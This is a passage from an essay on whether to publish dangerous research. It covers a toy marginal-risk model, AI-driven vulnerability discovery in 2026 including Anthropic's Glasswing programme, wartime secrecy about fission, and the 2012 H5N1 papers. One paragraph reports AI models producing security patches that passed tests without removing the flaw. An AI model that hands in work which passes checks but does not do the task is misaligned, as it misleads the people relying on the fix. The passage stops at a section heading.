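But Shevlane and Dafoe also say authors should disregard the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature, which conflicts with the marginal-risk approach. If ten papers each supply a tenth of a dangerous method, each has a small marginal risk, so each author can justify publishing. Each paper then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release changes today, but to judge a policy, an assessor would need to fix the baseline at the start and add up everything the policy allows.

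### Two cases with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the factors interact. Suppose 20 criminal groups could use a result if somebody published it, and four of them would discover it anyway. Each group harms 100 people a month while nobody is protected, and proportionally fewer as protection spreads. If nobody publishes and no defence appears, the four groups harm 4 × 100 × 12 = 4,800 people in a year.

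In one case the result is a software flaw, and the finder publishes it when the patch comes out. On average, half the machines are unpatched during the first month, and a tenth remain unpatched for the other 11 months. This is equivalent to 0.5 + (11 × 0.1) = 1.6 months with every machine unpatched. At 100 people per group per month, the 20 groups harm 20 × 100 × 1.6 = 3,200 people.

In the other case, the result is a way to impersonate people, and there is no patch for it. Because of the publicity, a tenth of the population takes effective precautions, so the 20 groups harm 20 × 100 × 12 × 0.9 = 21,600 people.

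| | Software flaw | Impersonation method |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the knowledge if nobody publishes | 4 | 4 |
| Groups with the knowledge after publication | 20 | 20 |
| Average share unprotected in the year after publication | 13% | 90% |
| Victims without publication | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Victims with publication | 3,200 | 21,600 |

The attackers are the same in both cases, so the patch alone reverses the answer. More generally, publication reduces harm in this model when *u* < *a*, where *u* is the average share of people left unprotected after publication and *a* is the share of the attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway (here 4 out of 20, or 20%).

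The result for the flaw is sensitive to how many machines stay unpatched. If a fifth of them remain so after the first month instead of a tenth, the total rises to 5,400 and silence would have been better, even though most people installed the patch quickly. The result for impersonation is much firmer, because 18 of the 20 groups would have to discover the method independently for publication to break even.

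The model leaves a lot out. Real attackers differ in skill, and more of them would find the flaw as the year went on. The finder could also get the flaw patched and never publish the details, which would be better still if attackers could not learn from the patch.

### The conditions in 2026

AI has changed both *u* and *a* for software. CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, gained 93,450 entries in 2026 by 9 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It gained about 40,000 in all of 2024. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year.

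Attackers now seem more likely to find a flaw even if nobody publishes it. Silvanovich expects different people, some of them malicious, to discover the same flaw more often, and Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives the same reason for Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadline. Some direct evidence comes from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, who found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. (Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.) In these cases defenders found the same flaws as Anthropic, and attackers with similar tools presumably can too.

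Flaws can still be fixed, but people have to write and check the fixes, even with current AI. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws and rarely got a complete repair. Some patches passed the tests without removing the cause of the flaw, and others changed how the program behaved. The researchers deliberately chose complex flaws, and both companies have since released stronger models, so the results are weak evidence of how well AI patches ordinary flaws at the end of 2026.

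The biggest change is that fixes must spread faster. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, described two delays in getting a patch to users. A company that builds its product from other people's code must first adopt their fix, and its customers must then install the update. Attackers used to need time too, to study the patch and work out what it fixed. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that they need none, which makes the month when half the machines are unpatched the most dangerous one.

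### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, argued that defenders should have a head start because other companies would soon have similar models and no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

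Managing access to a tool for finding flaws in this way goes further than delaying publication of the details of one flaw. In terms of the invented model, Anthropic was trying to keep *a* low for long enough to reduce *u*. In the first weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the AI model rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

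At first Anthropic required the partners to keep their findings inside the programme, so they could not warn others who used the same code. Lawmakers in Washington worried that the restrictions would hinder wider defence, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. In May Anthropic relaxed the terms and let partners tell regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026).

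The head start was short. On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards, and offered Mythos 5 to vetted defenders. Three days later the US government used export controls to recall Mythos 5 worldwide, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October Anthropic had merged Glasswing with another access programme and sorted users into three tiers.

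Outsiders can measure only part of what the programme achieved. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products and may not report it, but Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source software it scans. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it reports or plans to report, which keeps it accountable for details it withholds. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can later use it to check that Anthropic has not altered the description.

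By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic or the firms had reported 5,087 to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an independent check. Maintainers had patched 629 of those reported, or about one in eight. By May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or one in 16, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from the same page. The patched share has doubled since then, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

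VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, judges the programme much more harshly. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes among nearly 38,000 findings, with just 15 added since September, and called the result "a staggering failure". Some of this criticism rests on a misreading. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every patch that Anthropic knows of. By that broader count, maintainers added 208 patches over the same two months. Most of the 38,000 are also unchecked candidates that nobody has yet asked a maintainer to fix.

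Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own, so the jump from two duplicates to more than 1,600 suggests poor bookkeeping. Garrity also took the jump as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but it is weak evidence of that.

Other criticisms are better founded. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and he takes this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger. That is possible, but we would also expect few exploited flaws if defenders had patched them in time. Nor does the figure show what attackers would have done with the model.

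Anthropic does not dispute that people are the bottleneck. In October, it offered maintainers free scans whose results they could check themselves (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). This moves the work to people who were already overloaded, some of whom had asked the company to slow down. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many arrive.

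Others are trying to add capacity. In June about 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched Akrites, a shared team to handle flaws in critical open-source projects, as *Policy Pulse* reported.

Shorter deadlines will show how much of the delay more effort can remove. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 flaws that the team reported in 2026 and makers had dealt with by 3 November. Makers dealt with only 19 of them within 30 days. Another six flaws were past the 90-day limit with no fix, and five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Large companies can hire more people to meet a deadline, but a volunteer with hundreds of reports and 30 days for each cannot. If the volunteer misses the deadline, attackers will get the details before users have a fix to install.

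## Nuclear fission, 1939–1946: physicists try to keep results secret

Nuclear fission, unlike a software flaw, cannot be patched. In 1939 a few physicists realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and that German scientists could read whatever they published about it. They tried twice to keep their results out of print. The first attempt collapsed within weeks, and the second began a year later and lasted until after the war. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed both attempts from private papers and interviews.

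Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was behind both attempts. In the early 1930s he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron striking one atom would release more neutrons, which would strike others. He persuaded the British government to keep his patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and suspected him of wanting money. Their doubts were reasonable at the time. The patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody yet knew to exist, the historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014).

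### Why the number of neutrons mattered

In December 1938, scientists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Fission releases energy, but a single nucleus releases far too little to be useful. Physicists needed to know whether a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons that could split others, and if so, how many.

The number of neutrons released per fission matters because many of them never split another nucleus. Some escape from the uranium, and other atoms absorb some of the rest. Suppose that 45% of neutrons, an invented figure, do split another nucleus. If each fission releases two neutrons, it causes 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 further fissions on average, and the reaction dies out. A hundred fissions become about 35 after ten rounds. At 2.5 neutrons, which is close to the true value, they become about 325, and at 3.5 they become about 9,400. A physicist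 who knew only that fission releases neutrons could therefore see that a chain reaction was conceivable, but needed the number to begin to judge whether it would work.

### The first attempt, spring 1939

Szilard was unemployed and in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He went to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, and urged secrecy. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

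On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group he believed was working on fission. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and said he would cable if the physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 16 March *Nature* published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

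Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the American journal *Physical Review* that same day, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

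When news of the French paper reached New York, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, and argued that if Columbia withheld its results, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, because the Americans would see his results without sharing theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, who did not decide right away.

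Szilard's friends did not wait for Pegram, and on 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington also studying neutrons from uranium. John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, joined too. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he agreed to cooperate.

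The French refused. Their first cable called the plan "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported that the Washington group had detected neutrons. Szilard replied that these were delayed neutrons, which the fragments of the nucleus gave off some seconds after it split, and that the report was harmless. On 7 April Joliot-Curie answered that he had studied the question and would publish.

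Weart found that the French had several other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues expected nuclear power long before any bomb, since the bombs physicists then imagined would have needed tons of uranium. They also feared losing research money if others published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They also thought manuscripts passing between four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

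Most of this was sensible, but the French were wrong to believe that laboratories everywhere were racing to do the same experiment. Only Columbia was doing anything similar, and it had already asked its journal to wait. The French belief that somebody else would publish anyway helped make that happen. After the French refusal, Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published too.

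On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, compared with Columbia's estimate of about two. The French figure was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was, and it convinced many physicists. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office.

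Historians differ over how much the French paper mattered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, says the paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes. That is probably too strong. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, emphasises in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that physicists in several countries were already pursuing the same research and knew it might lead to a bomb. The paper may well have brought their governments in sooner, but a few months' silence would not have stopped physicists elsewhere from measuring neutrons themselves.

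### The second attempt, 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals continued to publish fission research much as before. Szilard, who had failed to persuade the French to withhold their results, now had to convince the Americans.

Szilard hoped for help from the government's uranium committee, which President Roosevelt had set up after a letter from him and Albert Einstein. He suggested topping up the salaries of young physicists, who would lose most by not publishing. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

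In February, Szilard had already sent *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. In April, he persuaded Herbert Anderson, one of Fermi's graduate students, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was in proof.

Szilard next wanted to keep a measurement of carbon secret. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily. The moderator must not absorb many neutrons itself, or the reaction will die out. Fermi and Anderson found that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the figure, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the figure to himself.

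In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a draft paper. It predicted that the common form of uranium, which is useless for a bomb, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn by steps into a new element, later named plutonium, that would split easily. Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that some official effort was under way, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

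Then, on 15 June, *Physical Review* published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced element 93, later named neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. McMillan and Abelson were studying new elements and had not connected their work with fission. The drug-discovery researchers would overlook a danger in much the same way eight decades later. A system that relies on authors to withhold their own dangerous papers will miss the ones they believe are harmless.

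By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better system. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and at a committee meeting around the start of June he spoke in favour of censorship. The academy's research council set up a committee on publications and put Breit in charge of the part that dealt with uranium. On his own initiative he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee circulated each paper by post for comment. It cleared harmless papers for publication and withheld the others, showing them only to a limited number of people working on the problem.

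Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled everything American journals published on fission. The government took no part in the committee's decisions, and the United States would not enter the war for another year and a half.

### Why it worked the second time

The war changed people's minds, and appeals to the fellowship of scientists became less persuasive. As France was falling to the German army, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

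The field was also small. Few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders mostly knew one another, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. Breit could reach almost all the relevant researchers by writing to a handful of editors. AI research does not share these conditions. Breit also had an official position, which Szilard had lacked, and he needed agreement in only one country, whereas the 1939 plan had required rival groups on two continents to trust each other by telegram.

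Government funding did more to sustain the secrecy than to start it. The uranium committee paid for some experiments but had little influence over what physicists published. In 1940 it became part of a larger government body for defence research, which grew into the main funder of fission work. After that, a physicist who published fission results would have risked losing both funding and access to everyone else's results.

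### Did secrecy keep Germany away from graphite?

The most famous claim for the second attempt at secrecy concerns Fermi's figure for carbon. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe reported that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, gives the usual account that Bothe made an error and the Germans dropped graphite as a moderator. They turned to heavy water, which was scarce, and never got enough. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have corrected the mistake and conceivably changed the course of the war.

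Others doubt that Bothe made a mistake. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who worked on the British and American bomb projects, wrote that Bothe measured correctly but that his graphite contained impurities too slight for chemists to detect. If so, Fermi's figure might still have helped the Germans, because a large disagreement between two good laboratories would have given them a reason to look for impurities.

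*Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, a newer study in EPJ led by Patrick Park of Princeton, casts doubt on that too. It reports that tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi as much as Bothe. Graphite became practical for the Americans only later that year, when they found a source of unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Boron is the impurity that matters most, because it absorbs neutrons strongly. On this account, the Germans made a reasonable decision about the graphite they had.

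Park's argument considerably weakens the claim for secrecy. The Americans had Fermi's 1940 figure all along and were still discouraged in the same way. The Germans would have needed the figure, a suspicion that their graphite was impure, and a supply of better graphite. Publication could have given them the figure and perhaps the suspicion, but not the graphite.

Germany's project had other problems. Peierls thought its scientists never carefully estimated how much material a bomb would need, and so tended to overestimate it. According to Holloway, when the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he wanted, Heisenberg requested so little money that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. In 2015, Grace judged that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the Germans "in expectation", meaning that secrecy was a good bet at the time. She also thought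 it may have made little difference to the outcome, because Germany was so far behind for unrelated reasons.

Secrecy harmed the Allies too. Two of Joliot-Curie's colleagues escaped to England in 1940 and kept working with heavy water. The British followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely moderator, although Fermi and Anderson had unpublished evidence to the contrary.

The case for withholding the plutonium work is stronger, if only because nobody has found a comparable reason to dismiss it. Turner's paper connected steps that even the discoverers of neptunium had not. A German reader could have worked out the rest from the discoverers' published paper, but Turner's would have made that unnecessary.

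### What Georgy Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, the country's nuclear research largely stopped, and Flerov joined the armed forces. He still followed foreign journals when he could, and he noticed that articles on uranium, which had appeared regularly before the war, had disappeared. He concluded that the work had become a military secret and that somebody was building a bomb (*Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, encyclopedia entry).

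In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to restart its nuclear research. He had correctly concluded, without a spy or a leaked document, that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb.

The Soviets got another hint when American physicists did not respond in print to his own discovery. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, quotes a recollection by Igor Golovin, the biographer of the Soviet project's leader, that this silence helped convince the Soviets that America was working on a bomb. Silence about one paper is weak evidence of secrecy, since scientists often ignore papers, but the disappearance of a whole subject just after it had become the most exciting one in physics is much stronger evidence.

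The Americans were also open about withholding research. During the war, TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that *Physical Review* had so little new research to print that it was appearing once a month instead of twice.

It is uncertain how much Flerov's letter changed. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw it. A 1995 review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books doubts that the letter would have been enough without the spies. A Soviet agent in London had obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible, which reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote. The secret police chief suspected a trap, and the government did not act on the report at first. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after intelligence about German work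 had also arrived.

Flerov inferred from the missing papers that a bomb was probably possible and that other countries thought so too, but their absence gave him no information about how to make one. Withholding the papers may still have been worthwhile, because detailed results would have helped a rival more. But a sudden silence works best when outsiders have no reason to look for it, and the same problem arose in cryptography in 2026. Breit's committee might have drawn less attention if it had kept a steady supply of fission papers in print, provided that enough of them were harmless.

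The physicists also failed to keep at least one important paper secret. Peierls wondered whether he should publish his calculation of how much material a chain reaction needs, then published it. According to Holloway, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton relied on it for their own calculation, which put the amount needed for a bomb at 10 kilograms.

### How the authors got their credit, and who kept the secrets

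Breit knew he was asking scientists to withhold papers that their careers depended on. He told them he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley, who discovered plutonium, submitted two letters on the new element to *Physical Review* in January and March 1941, but the journal did not print them until April 1946. A note on the first letter, Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946), *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, gives the date the journal received it and states that it "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". In 1951 Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on elements heavier than uranium.

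The arrangement worked because the journal recorded a date that everyone trusted and the secret eventually came out. It is less clear how well it served junior researchers. Five years is a long time for a graduate student to go without a publication, and Seaborg's prize is little evidence of how students fared. Many of those who joined the bomb project, though, presumably had employers who already knew what they had done.

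Deciding whether to print the papers was difficult even after the war. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters found in the journal's archives. In March 1946 Tate listed 18 withheld papers and asked Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, whether to go ahead. Condon thought more delay would only harm research, but he worried about "spy scare hysteria" and wanted to check every possible way. Tate then consulted Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that an article belonged to its author and that no law required an editor to consult anybody before printing it. He still advised Tate to ask, in case a paper broke the Espionage Act, but nobody knows whether Tate did.

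By then the physicists had long since lost control of the larger system of secrecy. Wellerstein told Grace that individuals first censored themselves, then journals did it for them, then civilian officials took over, and by 1943 the army was in charge. Most of those involved expected the secrecy to be temporary. In his book *Restricted Data*, quoted by Science for the People, Wellerstein writes that self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly, into a system of government control over scientific publication".

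After the war, many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb opposed this system and argued that there was "no secret to be kept", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts. In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to determine how the bomb worked and publish the details, over the objections of the War Department. But in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a legal category of "restricted data" for nuclear information. The law set no end date for the restrictions, whereas Breit's committee had asked authors to wait until the danger passed.

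## Altered bird flu, 2011–2012: biologists and governments dispute publication

Biologists debated dangerous research in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until the dangers were better understood. The following February, scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk.

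The Asilomar agreement, often cited as a model for restraint in science, limited experiments rather than papers. The scientists worried about accidents and discussed their worries in public. Their agreement lasted because a funder enforced it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the world's biomedical research, turned it into guidelines in 1976, and institutions must follow them as a condition of NIH funding for the work they cover, according to NIH (2026). In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards (NIH's *Request for Comment*, 2026).

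Asilomar therefore offered little guidance in 2011, when two groups of flu researchers had already done their experiments and wanted to publish them.

### Two papers and a request for cuts

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, began infecting people in 1997. By May 2012 WHO had confirmed 604 human cases, 357 of them fatal. Mild cases often go uncounted, so the true death rate may be lower. Nearly all had caught the virus from poultry, because it does not pass easily from person to person. NIH funded research into whether that could change. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually study in place of people.

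Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and said somebody had talked him into doing something "really, really stupid". The speech caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and America, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

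NIH did not recognise that the results were dual-use until the groups submitted their papers, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Fouchier, however, had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity and had used the code when he started the project. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier was convinced his research complied with it. In van der Bruggen's view, a code makes scientists think about biosecurity but cannot determine whether a particular experiment is acceptable.

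The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In 2005 the board had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic flu virus. This time it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed this recommendation to the journals on 20 December 2011. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called the move unprecedented.

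The government could only make requests because it had no authority over the journals. Gottron and Shea note that it had already failed once to sway a publisher over a paper with security risks. The editors held the papers back during the debate. They were also willing to consider leaving out the details, only if flu researchers and health officials could still get them, and the government promised to find a way to provide that access.

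In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

### The board changes its mind

WHO called a small meeting of flu and public health experts in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The group favoured publishing both papers in full. Two Americans did not support that conclusion: Paul Keim, the advisory board's acting chairman, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded the research (CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*). The choice of participants may have influenced the result, since flu specialists had the most to gain from the details.

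The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members read revised versions of both papers, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had clarified some scientific points.

The 12 members in the majority and the six in the minority had read the same manuscript but disagreed about how dangerous the virus was and whether the paper would help someone misuse it. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that Fouchier's altered virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not help anyone do harm soon. The minority thought the virus appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain and that the paper would help somebody misuse it in the near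 term. One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that a flawed review had led to flawed decisions.

The government accepted both recommendations in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, both with their methods included. The request for cuts had delayed Kawaoka's paper by about four and a half months and Fouchier's by about six.

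### Surveillance, accidents and misuse

Nobody seriously disputed that the main finding was important. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could ever spread easily between mammals, and the answer affected how much governments should spend on preparing for it. But the journals would still have published this conclusion under the board's first plan, so supporters of full publication needed to show that the details were useful too.

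Fouchier's group argued that the details were useful for surveillance. In an article in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012), the group wrote that if health officials knew which changes to look for, finding them in wild or farmed birds could prompt stronger measures to control the virus. The board's majority added that the details might help governments decide which vaccines to develop and stockpile.

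The minority replied that surveillance at the time could not spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Viruses in nature might also evolve differently from those in the laboratory, so looking for the published changes could distract officials from more important ones. Kawaoka himself said it was more important to look for viruses with dangerous traits than for particular mutations.

The majority relied partly on new field data that seemed to make the details more relevant to surveillance. Outsiders could not judge its strength because the data were unpublished. Even the majority said only that the details "may" help and that more research was needed.

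Critics on the other side feared an accident or deliberate misuse. Some pointed out that the 1918 flu virus devastated the world with a lower death rate than H5N1 had shown in people. Supporters of the research answered that both groups had worked under strict precautions, and the board's majority agreed. Cutting details from the papers would have done nothing to stop a virus escaping from the laboratories in Rotterdam or Madison. It could have reduced the risk of accidents only by making it harder for other laboratories, some perhaps less careful, to repeat the experiments. People who worried mainly about accidents were objecting to the research itself, which was already done by the time the dispute over publication began.

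The risk of misuse was a better reason for cutting details from the papers. Gottron and Shea report the concern that a published method could serve as a "roadmap" for someone who wanted a biological weapon. They also report the counterargument that following it would still take considerable skill and knowledge, and that nobody knew how the altered viruses would behave in people. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the "Goldilocks zone" was small, limited to trained virologists who could repeat the work but would not have thought of it. But the possible harm was enormous, and there was no equivalent of a software patch. Later in 2012, the board acknowledged that existing countermeasures were inadequate for a widespread outbreak of H5N1.

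That admission comes from NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), which set out four signs that researchers should consider not publishing a flu result in the usual way:

1. The research produces a virus that could do substantial harm to populations of people or animals.
2. The harm could come soon.
3. Vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures are missing, scarce or weak.
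4. Somebody could misuse the result with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

In 2012 the two sides disagreed most about the fourth sign, and the board conceded that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". Shevlane and Dafoe later asked similar questions about AI research.

The vote is weaker evidence for openness than it looks. After the March meeting, one member said the board would have preferred to keep its original recommendation to cut details from the papers, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. By then it was clear that if the journals cut the details, they could not get them to the people who needed them.

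### Why nobody could share the withheld details

The board's plan depended on a system for giving the details to selected people, but none existed. In December 2011 the government said it was working on one. In March the board asked about progress and learned that officials were still looking for one. In November the board reported that researchers could still only publish openly or restrict a result severely, for example by having the government classify it.

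Some of the obstacles were practical. Someone would have had to store the details and decide who could see them, including researchers who entered the field later. It was unclear how to punish a recipient who passed the details on, or how recipients could publish research that built on them. Fouchier had also spoken in Malta about his work before anyone asked him to keep it quiet, and scientists routinely discuss unpublished results at seminars.

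Export law complicated the dispute. As Gottron and Shea explain, the United States exempts "fundamental research" from its export controls, but only if researchers are free to publish the work and share it widely. Research loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication as a condition of funding. Researchers may then need a licence to send the results to a colleague abroad or to explain them to a foreign student in an American laboratory, which the law also treats as an export. For some nationalities, the government may refuse permission altogether.

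The plan was self-defeating because the journals would have triggered the export controls by removing the details for security reasons. CTV News reported that these laws would have made it impossible to share the missing data, although many of the health officials who needed it worked in other countries.

Public-records law posed a different problem. Under the Freedom of Information Act, US federal agencies must release documents to anyone who requests them unless an exemption applies. An agency that held the details to share with approved researchers might have had to release them to other people too, unless it classified them. Classifying them would have shut out most of those researchers.

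There was also a diplomatic reason for openness. In 2011 WHO's members had agreed on a framework under which countries share samples of flu viruses and in return share in the benefits of research on them. In December WHO worried that the H5N1 studies could undermine this agreement (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012)). By February its experts were more concerned about secrecy, because a country that had supplied viruses might stop if Americans and Europeans kept the results to themselves.

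Gregory Breit's committee shared withheld fission papers in 1940, but nearly all its readers were in one country. The people who needed the flu data were spread across the world, and many worked for governments that did not trust one another. In 2012 nobody had prepared a system in advance for sharing such data selectively. Developers of AI models for biology have since found ways to restrict access to data and models.

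The failure made a similar compromise less likely. *Nature*'s editors announced that they would no longer consider removing key details from a paper or limiting them to selected readers. The editor of *Science* still supported an international system for sharing sensitive results with people who needed them.

### The Dutch export licence

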